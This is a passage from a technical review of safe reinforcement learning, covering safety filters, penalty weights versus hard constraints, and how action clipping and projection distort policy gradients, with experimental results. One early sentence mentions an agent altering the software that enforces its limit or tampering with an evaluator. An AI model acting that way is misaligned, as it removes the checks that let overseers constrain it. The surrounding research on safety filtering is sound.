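Training can also change the filter if the filter is a neural network. *FAITH* trains its filter alongside the policy but with a separate objective, so the policy's reward never directly pushes the filter to permit more. However, the filter learns from the agent's stored experience, and the policy determines which situations that experience covers. If the policy stopped going near dangerous states, the filter would stop receiving new data about them and could lose its ability to handle them. *FAITH* therefore keeps earlier unsafe and borderline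 transitions in the store. Freezing the filter before training would avoid the problem, but the filter could not then learn about states that the agent reaches only later.

If an agent's actions can alter the software that enforces the limit, the guarantee no longer applies. Wahi therefore treats changed permissions and tampering with an evaluator as changes to the problem itself.

### A large penalty with the same optimum

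Under the right conditions, a large enough penalty is exact, meaning that it leads to the same optimal policy as the hard constraint. One could therefore object that the hard constraint adds nothing. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves a related result for agents that also earn reward for acting unpredictably. For any chosen level of risk and any chosen precision, the best policy under any large enough penalty stays within that risk. Wherever the agent can still remain safe, that policy is also within the chosen precision of the best constrained policy.

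These results describe the best policy for a given penalty, but training passes through many other policies first. In the small task, a penalty weight of 4 is more than enough to put the optimum at 1, but gradient ascent from 0 with a learning rate of 0.25 produces 1, 1.75, 1.31, 0.98 and 1.74 as its first five actions, three of which exceed the limit. Clipping would keep all five executed actions at or below 1.

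An agent can earn a high return while still violating its constraints. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents to cross a slippery grid with pools of lava. An agent without a filter reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Filters that limited the risk to 1% or 0.1% kept violations few but not zero, which is expected because these filters tolerate some risk.

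The equivalence also depends on conditions staying the same. In the small task, doubling the reward made a weight of 4 too low. Krasowski and colleagues add that trained agents struggle in unfamiliar states, so even a correctly defined reward does not guarantee a safe policy. A filter kept in place after training still limits the action in the small task to 1.

Other changes can make the filter fail. If the cart's brakes wear and the lowest available action becomes −0.8 instead of −1, the filter still permits 0.4 at d = 12 and v = 4. This takes the cart to a speed of 4.4 at 7.6 metres from the wall. It now needs 10 metres to stop, so it crashes. The filter protects the agent from changes in the reward and the policy, but not from changes in the system that it models.

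### Checking a set instead of a weight

With a hard constraint, the designer may choose the wrong set of allowed actions instead of the wrong penalty weight. These two errors differ in how easily the designer can find them and in how much damage they do.

To check a penalty weight, the designer has to know the shadow price, which depends on the reward, every state the agent may reach and what the agent can learn to do. Checking whether an action belongs in the allowed set requires knowing only what the action does, so the designer can do it before training, and the result remains valid if the reward changes. The designer can also check each limit separately. For example, an engineer who knows that a motor overheats above a certain torque can set that limit without knowing what the robot is for.

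When the limit applies to the action itself, a small error in the set of allowed actions has a small effect. If the designer sets the limit in the small task at 1.1 instead of 1, the agent exceeds the intended limit by 0.1. The same 10% error in the penalty weight, 2.7 instead of 3, makes the agent exceed the limit by 0.3. If the reward were 3a, any weight below 3 would make the agent choose the largest action available.

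A limit on outcomes can magnify an error in the set of permitted actions. If the filter for the cart permits 0.5 instead of 0.4 at d = 12 and v = 4, full braking afterwards stops the cart half a metre beyond the wall. The designer therefore has to check the model as well as the limit, and an accurate model is not necessarily safe. Dalal and colleagues found that a model fitted to less varied data, with one action repeated throughout each episode, predicted more accurately but worked less well as a filter. Its accuracy on that data was a poor guide to how it would perform on the actions the filter had to check.

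A filter can also fail when its model is estimated from limited data. If an action makes a robot slip 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that 20 trials produce no slip, and a filter that uses the observed rate as the true rate would then treat the action as perfectly safe. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows in experiments that filters based on such single estimates can violate their safety requirement. Its own method accounts for all the probabilities that are consistent with the data. After 20 trials without a slip, for example, a 95% confidence bound still allows a slip rate of up to about 14%. The resulting guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty, and the filter becomes less restrictive as data accumulate.

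It is hardest to check that the set leaves out every route to the unwanted result. Testing individual actions cannot settle this in a complicated domain, because the designer would have to think of each route first. *nearest unblocked* therefore recommends listing what an agent may do instead of what it may not. A list of permitted actions keeps out any dangerous action the designer forgets, which a list of forbidden actions would let through.

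The filters that Krasowski and colleagues survey follow this principle. They execute an action only if they can verify that it is safe, using a simplified model that has to include every behaviour of the real system that matters for safety. If the model does include them all, the filter may reject a safe action but never accepts an unsafe one. The designer still has to decide what counts as safe. A car can satisfy its hard constraint and still be in a crash because, as Krasowski and colleagues note, designers often weaken the safety requirement to exclude collisions that other road users make inevitable.

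## What clipping does to the learning signal of a random policy

Clipping turns every raw action beyond the limit into the same executed action, an effect known as *action aliasing*. A Gaussian policy can still learn from its draws below the limit, but these become rare if the mean moves far beyond it.

### The gradient with clipping in place

In the version of the small task with the reward r(a) = −(a − 0.5)², the best action lies inside the limit. The policy draws a raw action â from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ = 0.5, and the agent executes min(1, â). The expected reward is

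J(μ) = ∫ r(min(1, â))·π(â) dâ

where the integral covers all raw actions. Only the density π depends on μ, and its derivative equals π times the derivative of log π. The gradient is therefore

∂J/∂μ = E[ r(min(1, â))·(â − μ)/σ² ]

The second factor, the derivative of log π(â), is the *score* of the raw action. To estimate the gradient, the software multiplies the executed action's reward by the raw action's score and averages the products over many draws.

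A different form of the same gradient is easier to interpret. Raising the mean slightly raises every draw, but it changes the executed action only when the draw is below the limit. The gradient is thus the average slope of the reward, with each clipped draw counted as zero:

∂J/∂μ = E[ r′(â) if â < 1, otherwise 0 ]

| Mean μ | Draws clipped | Gradient with clipping | Gradient without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
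| 0.5 | 16% | +0.24 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.10 | −1 |
| 1.5 | 84% | −0.075 | −2 |
| 2 | 98% | −0.014 | −3 |
| 3 | 99.997% | −0.00002 | −5 |

At a mean of 3, only about one draw in 32,000 falls below the limit. A single update with a learning rate of 0.25 would move the mean from 3 to 1.75 if there were no limit, but with clipping, gradient ascent takes roughly 20,000 updates to bring the mean back inside the limit, even with the exact gradient. This is a case of the *zero-gradient problem*, although the gradient of a Gaussian policy never quite reaches zero here and only becomes too small to be useful.

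The gradient at a mean of 0.5 is positive because clipping reduces the loss from high draws but not from low ones. A raw action of 1.5 executes as 1 and has a loss of 0.25, while a raw action of −0.5 has a loss of 1. With σ fixed at 0.5, the best mean is therefore about 0.76. If training also reduces σ, the best mean moves back towards 0.5.

### When the estimate is biased

A gradient estimate is unbiased if its average equals the true gradient of the objective. Papers differ on whether clipping causes bias, mainly because they use different objectives or estimates.

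*Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (Fujita and Maeda, 2018) treats clipping as part of the environment. A raw action beyond the limit then has the same value as the limit, and the objective is J as defined above, so scoring the raw action gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of J.

Chou, Maturana and Scherer (2017), in *Improving Stochastic Policy Gradients in Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead write that physical limits on actions introduce a bias when the policy is Gaussian. Petrazzini and Antonelo (2021), in *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution*, give a derivation that they also credit to Chou and colleagues. For every draw beyond the limit, they count an error of

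(score of â) × (value of the limit − value of â)

At a mean of 1.5, these errors average +1.92 in the example, which is the difference between −0.075 and −2. The estimate is therefore biased if the objective is the expected reward of *unclipped* actions. But Petrazzini and Antonelo also say that the environment responds to an out-of-range action as if it were the limit. The two values in the formula are then equal, so the error is zero. The reward may also be undefined for a torque that a physical motor cannot produce.

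The critic can still introduce bias if it takes raw actions as input and predicts the wrong values for those beyond the limit. Eisenach, Yang and colleagues (2018) say in *Marginal Policy Gradients* that whether there is bias depends on how the value function is modelled.

Scoring the *clipped* action as if the Gaussian had drawn it biases the gradient estimate under both objectives. At a mean of 1.5, the software would give every clipped draw a score of (1 − 1.5)/0.25 = −2, although their raw scores average +0.58. The estimated gradient then averages +0.47 instead of −0.075, which moves the mean further from the limit.

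Adding 1 to every reward cannot change which policy is best, and the true gradient stays at −0.075, but the estimate changes from +0.47 to −1.70. It shifts because the scores of the clipped actions average about −2.17, whereas those of the raw actions average zero and would cancel out a constant reward. Subtracting the policy's average reward before computing the estimate reduces the error, but the estimate is still only −0.026, about a third of the true gradient.

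*Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (Liu, Teng and colleagues, 2025) derives the bias of this second estimate and concludes that it favours actions beyond the valid range. In the example, the bias favours such actions only for some choices of the constant. Eisenach and colleagues call the method *off-policy*, meaning the actions do not come from the distribution the update assumes.

### Noise from actions that make no difference

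Scoring the raw action gives the right gradient on average, but individual estimates vary widely. Suppose the mean and the upper limit are both 1, and the policy draws 1.01 one time and 2.5 another. The agent executes 1 both times, but the scores are 0.04 and 6. If something unrelated to the action raises the return by the same amount each time, the update moves the mean 150 times as far after the second draw. Such errors cancel out over many draws, but a training batch may contain only a few.

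At a mean of 1.5, the true gradient is −0.075, and the estimate from a single draw has a standard deviation of 0.42. At a mean of 3, the standard deviation is 0.5, or about 20,000 times the size of the gradient, so it would take about 400 million draws to bring the typical error of the average down to the size of the gradient.

Subtracting the critic's prediction from the reward reduces the noise. If the critic predicts exactly −0.25 at a mean of 3, each clipped draw earns the predicted reward and contributes nothing to the estimate. The estimate is then zero until a draw falls below the limit, so it has no noise but still almost no signal. In a task with many steps, later events also affect the return, and a prediction from the current state cannot remove all of that variation.

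### How the mean and the spread drift outward

When the limit is the best permitted action, nothing stops the mean from moving past it. With the original reward of 4a − a²/2, every draw below the limit would earn more if it were higher, so the gradient is positive at every mean. The gradient is about 1.7 at a mean of 1, 0.07 at 2 and 0.0001 at 3. Moving the mean from 2 to 3 hardly changes the executed actions, but it makes it much harder for the mean to return if a smaller action later becomes better.

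In *Truncated Gaussian Policy for Debiased Continuous Control*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that the largest means of policies trained on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task in which actions must lie between −1 and 1, reached 3 to 5 in absolute value. They describe a feedback loop in which actions at the limits make up much of the agent's experience, so training has more opportunities to reinforce them and the agent tries intermediate actions less often. They call this a "boundary action bias". Here bias has a third meaning, the policy's tendency to choose extreme actions rather than an error in the gradient.

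Clipping can also make the spread grow. Without a limit, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to σ is −1 in the example, so training makes the policy less random. With clipping and a mean of 1.5, the gradient is +0.08, because a wider spread puts more draws inside the limit, where the better actions are. With a mean of 3, it is only 0.0001, so training hardly changes the spread. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation shrank less in tasks where the agent often acted at the limits.

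Liu and colleagues describe a stronger feedback loop. A wider spread produces more draws beyond the limit, and the squared distance of these draws from the mean enters the gradient for σ even though the executed actions are clipped. If the software computes log-probabilities from the raw actions, however, the extra distance adds noise to the gradient without consistently widening the spread. The spread then grows by chance, or because more randomness earns more reward, as it does at a mean of 1.5.

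### Scoring the event of being clipped

Fujita and Maeda remove the noise by giving all draws beyond the same limit the same score. For an upper limit of 1, their *clipped action policy gradient* uses

- ∂ log π(â)/∂μ if â < 1
- ∂ log P(â ≥ 1)/∂μ if â ≥ 1

Here P(â ≥ 1) is the probability of a draw at or above the limit, which is also the probability of executing the limit. A lower limit works in the same way. The expected gradient stays the same because

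∫ π·(∂ log π/∂μ) dâ = ∂P/∂μ = P·(∂ log P/∂μ)

when the integral covers the draws from 1 upwards. The new score is therefore the average of the raw scores over the clipped draws. Since all these draws earn the same expected return, replacing their scores by the average leaves the gradient unchanged and removes the variation between them. The variance falls unless the raw scores were already constant beyond each limit.

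With a mean of 1, the draws of 1.01 and 2.5 now both have a score of 1.6 for the mean. Their raw scores for σ are −2 and 16, so after the same good result, the first draw narrows the spread and the second widens it. The new score for σ is zero for both, because half of all draws exceed the limit whatever the spread.

When the policy's mean is 1.5, the standard deviation of a single estimate falls from 0.42 to 0.21. When the mean is 3, it falls from 0.5 to 0.008, so about 110,000 draws are enough, compared with 400 million for the old estimate. But the average estimate is still −0.00002, so even with a perfect estimate, it takes roughly 20,000 updates to bring the policy's mean back.

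For actions with several components, Fujita and Maeda apply the replacement to each component separately. Their proof requires the policy to draw the components independently in each state, as a Gaussian policy commonly does. They also consider a reward that penalises raw actions far out of range. A designer might add this penalty to stop the mean from drifting. Draws that are clipped to the same action can then earn different immediate rewards, so the software has to multiply the immediate reward by the raw score. Later rewards still depend only on the executed action, so the software can multiply them by the new score.

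Eisenach and colleagues generalise the method to any fixed transformation between the sampled action and the executed action. Their *marginal policy gradient* uses the probability of the executed action, whichever sampled action produced it. For clipping, they also prove a stronger variance result that does not require the action's components to be independent.

Their main application is a computer game in which the agent chooses a direction. The policy draws a point in the plane, and the software keeps only its direction from the origin, so (1, 1) and (3, 3) lead to the same move. The ordinary score also depends on the point's distance from the origin, which adds noise because that distance has no effect on the game. Scoring only the direction removes this noise, and it substantially improved on the standard gradient in the game and in a navigation task. The approach could in principle work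 for other limits, but only if the software can calculate how likely each executed action is.

### The clipping in PPO

*Proximal policy optimization*, or PPO, is a widely used training algorithm that clips something else. It limits how much an update gains from changing the probability of an action. As Petrazzini and Antonelo give it, PPO maximises the average of

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

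where ρ is the probability density of the drawn action under the new policy divided by its density under the old one, A is the estimated advantage of the action over what the critic expected, and ε is often 0.2. If an action did better than expected and its ratio has already passed 1.2, raising the ratio further no longer increases the objective. This discourages large policy changes in one round of training, but it puts no limit on the action. The mean can still reach 3 over many rounds.

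Action clipping interacts with PPO's clipping of the probability ratio. If an update moves the mean from 1 to 1.1, the ratios for the earlier draws of 1.01 and 2.5 are 0.98 and 1.79. With positive advantages, PPO stops learning from the second draw but not from the first, although the agent executed 1 in both cases. If the software uses the probability of executing the limit instead of the density of the raw action, both ratios are 1.16.

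### Beta policies and squashed Gaussians

A Beta policy needs no clipping, so its raw and executed actions are the same. Chou and colleagues call it bias-free for this reason. The dispute over the objective also doesn't arise for a Beta policy.

A Beta policy can still learn slowly near a limit. On a range from 0 to 1, its mean is α/(α + β), which rises with α at a rate of β/(α + β)². This rate is 0.125 when α = β = 2, but only 0.0001 when α = 99 and β = 1, where the mean is 0.99. Fujita and Maeda point out a related advantage of clipped Gaussians, which can execute the limit itself with high probability by moving the mean outward. A Beta policy has to become almost deterministic to choose actions near the limit equally often.

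Squashing a Gaussian draw with tanh keeps different raw actions distinct, but the differences shrink quickly as the raw actions move away from zero. The slope of tanh at â is 1 − tanh²(â), which is 1 at â = 0, 0.07 at 2, 0.01 at 3 and 0.00002 at 6. Algorithms that differentiate the critic through the executed action multiply the critic's slope by this factor. For the reward −(a − 0.5)² with an action range from −1 to 1, a raw mean of 3 and σ = 0.5, the average gradient is about −0.015. This is about 600 times as large as the gradient with clipping at the same mean, but at a mean of 6 the tanh gradient would also be close to zero.

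PPO uses the score, which is the derivative of the log density with respect to μ and σ, instead of the critic's slope. Squashing a raw Gaussian action with tanh doesn't change its score, because the correction that tanh adds to the log density depends on â but not on μ or σ. Raw actions of 3 and 4 therefore have different scores, even though they execute as 0.995 and 0.999 and earn almost the same reward. This adds noise to the gradient estimate, similar to the noise from clipping.

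The choice between the two distributions also depends on the training algorithm. *Soft actor-critic* differentiates through the random draw, which is easy for a Gaussian written as μ + σz but harder for a Beta distribution. *Soft Actor-Critic with Beta Policy via Implicit Reparameterization Gradients* (2024) computes the derivative of the draw indirectly. The Beta policy did better than a plain Gaussian and about as well as a Gaussian squashed with tanh, the usual choice for this algorithm.

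### Results in simulation and on robots

Fujita and Maeda first tested their method on a task with one state and a reward that was highest at zero, the centre of the range. The method learned faster than the ordinary gradient when each update used only five samples. The difference grew when the policy started with a wide spread or a mean far from zero, and almost disappeared with batches of 100.

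They then trained agents on ten simulated control tasks, mostly walking or other movement, with 50 runs for each combination of task, algorithm and gradient. Their tabulated results show significant improvements with the new gradient on seven tasks with PPO and on four with TRPO, an older algorithm that uses much larger batches, though their text gives the counts as three and seven. In longer runs with a simulated humanoid, the new gradient raised the average return over training by 17% with PPO and 22% with TRPO. One other long run with PPO did slightly worse with the new gradient.

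Early results for Beta policies were also good. Chou and colleagues reported that they learned faster and scored higher than Gaussian policies under two other algorithms. Petrazzini and Antonelo used PPO to train five agents of each kind to land a simulated spacecraft. When the agents sampled actions from their policies, the Beta agents averaged 273.6 points and the Gaussian agents 219.0.

Lee and colleagues' comparison is less favourable to the Beta policy. They trained six kinds of policy with PPO on eight simulated tasks, with ten runs each. Two of the policies used a *truncated Gaussian*, which cuts off the distribution at the action limits and rescales the rest. One of these, the scale-adjusted version, also narrows the spread as the mean approaches a limit, so the policy can choose actions near that limit more reliably. The table gives average scores, on a scale from 0 for a policy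 that was worst on every task to 1 for a policy that was best on every task.

| Policy | Initial σ = 0.5 | Initial σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped Gaussian | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Clipped action policy gradient | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Truncated Gaussian | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Scale-adjusted truncated Gaussian | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Gaussian squashed with tanh | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Beta | 0.31 | not tested |

This scale can make small differences look large, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the performance gaps were not that big. The ranking also varied by task. The Beta policy came last overall but did best on the humanoid task.

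Policies that avoided the action limits did not reliably score higher. In five of the eight tasks, clipped Gaussian policies chose actions in the top or bottom 1% of the range about 10% to 30% of the time, while bounded distributions did so 0% to 2% of the time. But three of the four bounded policies scored lower than the clipped Gaussian when σ started at 0.5. Some tasks, such as swimming, seem to benefit from extreme actions. Policies trained with the clipped action policy gradient chose extreme actions about as often as those trained with the ordinary gradient and still scored higher, which suggests that noise in the gradient estimates was part of the problem.

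Clipped Gaussians remain common in robotics. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that mainstream systems for four-legged walking typically train Gaussian policies with PPO. They instead used a Beta policy to teach a four-legged robot to ride a skateboard. The real robot succeeded in 60% to 100% of trials, depending on the surface and disturbances. The same system with a Gaussian policy failed in all six conditions because its large torques triggered the robot's joint protection.

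The experiment is strong evidence for the Beta policy on that robot, but it does not isolate the effect of clipping on the gradient. Rewards for correct contact with the board were rare, and Liu and colleagues think the Gaussian policy widened its spread to find them. Designers have less reason to expect such a difference if their robot seldom reaches its limits or their training uses very large batches.

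## What projection does to the learning signal of a deterministic policy

A deterministic policy outputs only one action in each state, so when that action is beyond the limit, the policy has no samples inside the limit to learn from, as a Gaussian policy occasionally would. In the version of the small task with the reward −(a − 0.5)², a policy with θ = 2 executes min(1, 2) = 1, and it would also execute 1 with θ = 1.9 or θ = 2.1. The derivative of the reward with respect to θ is therefore zero, and gradient ascent leaves θ at 2, although an action of 0.5 would earn more.

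Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, diagnosed this zero-gradient problem and believed they were the first to discuss it for reinforcement learning with limits on actions. Their example is a network whose output must not be negative. Projection replaces every negative output with 0, as a rectified linear unit does, so no gradient passes back through those outputs. They expect the problem to be worst early in training, when raw actions are likely to lie far from the feasible set.

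### The chain rule through a projection

With several action components, a projection usually removes only part of the signal. For a raw action beyond a single linear limit w·a ≤ b, differentiating the projection formula gives the matrix

M = I − w·wᵀ/‖w‖²

where I is the identity matrix. If the filter is part of the policy, M is the factor ∂a/∂â in the policy's gradient, so the critic's slope has to pass through it.

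For the two motors with a₁ + a₂ ≤ 3, w is (1, 1), and M turns a signal (x, y) into ((x − y)/2, (y − x)/2). Projection maps the raw actions (3, 2) and (4, 3) to the same executed action, (2, 1). The table lists three possible slopes of the critic at (2, 1) and the result of applying M to each.

| Critic's slope at (2, 1) | Direction | Signal after M |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | straight back inside | (0, 0) |
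| (1, −1) | along the boundary | (1, −1) |
| (−2, 0) | partly inside, partly along | (−1, 1) |

M removes the component of the reward gradient perpendicular to the boundary. Suppose the reward is −(a₁ − 1.5)² − (a₂ − 0.5)², which is highest at (1.5, 0.5), inside the limit. A raw action of (4, 2) executes as (2.5, 0.5), where the gradient is (−2, 0). M turns this into (−1, 1), so training moves the raw action parallel to the boundary until it reaches (3.5, 2.5), which executes as (2, 1). The gradient there is (−1, −1), which M reduces to zero, so training stops at a reward of −0.5, although the maximum is 0.

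When the executed action is at a corner, the policy receives no learning signal. For example, a raw action of (5, 1) executes as (3, 0), which reaches both the limit on total power and the lower limit on the second motor. Small changes to the raw action in any direction leave the executed action at (3, 0), so M is zero. In general, each independent limit that the executed action reaches removes one direction from the signal.

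Gros and colleagues give the formula for any set with a sufficiently regular boundary. If the sides are flat, it is M = N·Nᵀ, where the columns of N are perpendicular unit vectors along which the executed action can still move. A curved boundary also weakens the signal along these directions. If the feasible set is a disc of radius 1 and the raw action lies 3 units from its centre, a small sideways change in the raw action moves the executed action only a third as far.

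Gros and colleagues warn that leaving M out generally gives a biased gradient. Suppose the reward is −(a₁ − 3)² − 4(a₂ − 2)² and the raw action is (3, 2). At the executed action (2, 1), the slope is (2, 8), which M turns into (−3, 3). Following this signal leads the raw action to (2.4, 2.6), which executes as the best permitted action, (1.4, 1.6). Without M, the update also contains an outward component of (5, 5). This component doesn't affect the executed action in the present state, but it changes the network's parameters, which also determine the actions in every other state.

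### Why the critic goes flat

A designer who treats the filter as part of the environment doesn't need to compute M, because the critic takes the raw action as its input. But every raw action (2 + t, 1 + t) with t above zero, such as (3, 2) or (4, 3), leads to the same next state and reward, so an accurate critic gives them all the same value. At a corner, a wedge of raw actions shares one value. This is action aliasing, and Markgraf and colleagues prove that it makes the critic flat in exactly the directions that M would have removed.

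With perfect critics, the two designs would therefore compute the same gradient. The value of a raw action equals the value of the executed action, and differentiating this produces M again. The designs differ once the critic has errors. A learned critic is a smooth approximation, and beyond the limit it may continue the trend it learned from permitted actions. If reward rises towards the inside, the critic's value may also rise inwards where it should be flat, and this error brings the raw action back. The error could also push the raw action further out. When the filter is part of the policy, M removes the perpendicular component of the gradient regardless of the critic's errors.

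Markgraf and colleagues illustrate both cases for a single state of a simulated quadrotor over 50 policy updates. Without a filter, the policy reached the best action, which was safe. With the filter in the environment, its action never entered the safe set and, even after projection, would not have been the best one. With the filter in the policy, the policy did not improve in the perpendicular direction and also missed the best action.

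The best achievable return is still the same in both designs, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that filtering during training need not rule out an optimal policy. But Markgraf and colleagues point out that training seldom finds the best policy when states and actions are continuous.

### Three ways to penalise the correction

The most common repair with the filter in the environment is to deduct reward for the size of the correction:

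r − w‖â − a‖²

In the small task, raw actions of 2 and 3 still execute as 1, but with w = 1 they now incur penalties of 1 and 4, so the critic can learn which is closer to the limit.

Like the quadratic penalty on violations, the squared distance has a slope of zero at the limit. With the reward −(a − 0.5)², a weight of 1 and a learning rate of 0.25, exact gradient ascent moves the raw action from 2 to 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125, and it keeps approaching 1 without reaching it. With a weight of 2.5, the first update moves the action past the limit to 0.75, where only the ordinary reward determines the gradient. The plain distance, which Lin and colleagues used in one of their baselines, keeps its full slope up to the limit, so it moves the action across the limit with any weight.

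In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) nevertheless found that penalising the squared distance between the proposed and corrected actions worked best in their experiments with a small drone. They see two advantages over a penalty for breaking a constraint. A correction identifies an unsafe proposal before any violation occurs, and its size measures how unsafe the proposal was.

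A reward penalty does not fix the learning signal when the filter is inside the policy, because the critic's signal still passes through M. Designers instead subtract w‖â − a‖² directly from the policy's objective. This *added loss* acts on the raw action without passing through the critic, but it penalises only the current step's correction. Suppose the cart is 12 metres from the wall, moving at a speed of 4, and the policy outputs 0.4, the highest permitted action. The filter corrects nothing, so the added loss is zero. On the next step, only full braking is safe. If the policy outputs 0 there, the filter changes it to −1, a correction that the first action made necessary.

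Markgraf and colleagues propose accounting for such delayed effects with a *penalty critic*, a second critic that takes the raw action and predicts the discounted sum of all corrections from that step on. With w = 1 and a discount of 0.9, the cart's first action would have a predicted penalty of at least 0.9. The software computes the slope of this prediction with respect to the raw action, so M does not affect the slope, and subtracts it from the policy's gradient. In their illustrations, the added loss moved the policy only to the boundary, while the penalty critic also moved it inside.

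### Four tasks with both designs

Markgraf and colleagues tested the designs on four simulated tasks. The agent balances a pendulum in the first and a quadrotor in the second. In the third, a point-like robot seeks the shortest path to a goal around three obstacles, at least one of which always stands between the start and the goal. In the fourth, the agent controls a battery and a heat pump in a building with solar panels. It must keep the indoor temperature between 18 and 24 °C, and its reward falls as electricity costs rise or the temperature moves away from a set value.

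They trained each version seven times, with TD3, which learns a deterministic policy, and with A2C, which learns a stochastic one. The table shows the mean returns for TD3, where values closer to zero are better. For each repaired version, it shows the result for the best of the four weights they tried, which ranged from 0.1 to 2.

| Task | Filter in environment | With reward penalty | Filter in policy | With added loss | With penalty critic |
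|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without repairs, the version with the filter in the policy did much worse on three of the four tasks, and several of its training runs never converged. This fits the argument that an imperfect critic can soften the effect of aliasing while M cannot. Both repairs improved this version on every task. The added loss worked better in navigation, where the best permitted action usually lies on the boundary, and the penalty critic worked better on the other three.

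After repair, at least one of the two policy versions always matched or beat the environment version with a reward penalty in the researchers' statistical tests. Part of this advantage may come from selection, since the policy side had two methods with four weights each and the environment side had one method. Individual results also varied widely. In navigation, the standard deviations were around 20, larger than most of the differences in that row.

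The reward penalty did not reliably help. On the pendulum, the plain filter in the environment already had almost nothing to correct after training, and adding the penalty lowered the return to −13.2 with the best weight and −45.5 with the largest. Exploration noise may be one reason, because during training the filter also corrects noisy actions near the limit, and the agent is penalised for those corrections.

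For A2C, the two unrepaired designs gave identical returns on every task, as the theory predicts. The penalised versions should also agree, and they did on three tasks, but their tabulated returns on the energy task differ by up to 0.9. The repairs mattered most on the pendulum, where the plain version averaged −177. A reward penalty raised this to −25 at its best weight, and the added loss raised it to −7. With a reward penalty weight of 2, the average was only −156. In navigation, every repair made A2C slightly worse even at its best weight, and the larger reward penalties increased the number of corrections from 57 per run to 100.

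The policy versions also took 3 to 12 times longer to compute, whereas a reward penalty added no measurable time. Markgraf and colleagues conclude that the plain filter in the environment is a strong baseline, especially where a good penalty weight is hard to find. They consider the improved policy versions worth considering when the gain justifies the extra computation.

### Updates that never differentiate the projection

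Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by computing a better permitted action first and then training the network to output it. Their method builds on the *Frank-Wolfe algorithm*, a way to optimise within a convex set. For each state in a training batch, the software

1. projects the raw action â to a permitted action p,
2. takes the critic's slope g at p,
3. finds the permitted action c for which g·c is largest, and
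4. moves the network's output towards the target t = p + α(c − p), for some α between 0 and 1.

The target lies between two permitted actions, so it is permitted too. In the example in which training stopped at (2, 1), the raw action was (3, 2) and the slope was (−1, −1). The permitted action furthest in that direction is (0, 0). With α = 0.1, the target is (1.8, 0.9), and the network's output moves from (3, 2) towards it. The software uses the projection to compute p but never differentiates the projection, so M does not appear.

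The fourth step minimises (â − t)². Half the gradient of this expression is

(â − p) − α(c − p)

The term â − p is the gradient of the added loss, up to a constant. The Frank-Wolfe update therefore also pulls raw actions back to the feasible set, regardless of the critic's estimates, and adds a step towards higher predicted return.

For problems with finitely many states, Lin and colleagues prove that a version of their method without a neural network never makes the policy worse and converges to a point where no permitted direction improves it. The proof assumes smooth rewards and transitions. Without limits on the actions, the neural version makes the same updates as DDPG, the older deterministic-policy algorithm it is based on.

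They also measured how much of the learning signal a projection removes. In a simulated bike-sharing system, each action distributes 150 bikes over five stations with room for 35 bikes each. One of their baselines includes the projection in the network as a differentiable layer. The gradient with respect to the layer's output was never zero, but the gradient with respect to its input was close to zero for most of training, and the agent learned almost nothing. The stations can hold only 175 bikes in total, so the feasible set is small. Many raw actions probably projected to its corners, where the projection removes the most gradient.

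Their best-known comparison uses HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, and limits total power, which depends on how fast each joint is turning, to 20. They trained each algorithm five times and projected every raw action, so no executed action broke the limit. The Frank-Wolfe method reached an average return of 6,513, compared with 2,747 for DDPG with plain projection, 3,065 for DDPG with a penalty on the correction, and 1,399 for DDPG with the differentiable layer. In a simulated communication network, where the limits keep links from overloading, the Frank-Wolfe method had a larger lead over plain projection, with 13,771 against 1,514, but DDPG with the penalty reached 9,010.

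These figures are weaker evidence against a filter in the environment than they appear. Lin and colleagues' plain-projection baseline trains its critic only on executed actions, the mixed design that Kasaura and colleagues also found to work poorly. Lin and colleagues attribute the slow learning to the resulting inaccurate gradients, and a critic trained on raw actions would not have this fault. The penalised baseline has a similar problem, because its critic receives different deductions for the same executed action and has no input that would explain them.

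The raw actions of the Frank-Wolfe policy broke the power limit on 3% of steps, compared with more than 75% for PPO, TRPO and soft actor-critic. A policy whose actions are often corrected can still earn a high return. Soft actor-critic had the second-highest return in the comparison, at 4,874, while an algorithm designed for limits on total cost broke the power limit on about 15% of steps and had a return of 1,916.

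### Replacing the derivative or the projection

Software can also use the true projection to compute the executed action but a different derivative to update the policy. The simplest choice is to treat M as the identity matrix. In the example with the best action at (1.5, 0.5), the slope of (−1, −1) would then reach the network unchanged and move the raw action from (3, 2) back towards the feasible set. Gros and colleagues warn about this same omission. It helps when the reward favours actions inside the feasible set, but makes the raw action drift further out when the reward favours actions outside it.

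*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf et al., 2025) develops custom derivatives of this general kind for training in differentiable simulators. These simulators directly calculate how the reward changes with each action, so the algorithm does not have to estimate the slope by sampling. However, the gradient must then pass through the filter, and a derivative matrix that has lost rank discards information each time. On three simulated control tasks, the paper's filtered training did at least as well as unfiltered training, both in final return and in how much experience the agent needed.

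They also adapt a *ray mask*, a filter that moves actions along rays from a central point, as radial squashing does. A mapping that sends different raw actions to different outputs has a derivative of full rank, but the learning signal can still be small. With radial squashing from (1, 1), the derivative along the ray is 0.18 at a raw action of (2, 1.5) and 0.01 at (3, 2).

The learned one-to-one mapping in *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* avoids differentiation in another way. The software stores the policy's output in the simple space, before the mapping converts it into an action, and trains both the policy and the critic on that output. Different outputs lead to different actions, so the mapping doesn't make the critic flat. Only the projection after the mapping can still merge actions, and only when the mapping makes an error.

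### A penalty that no longer has to deter

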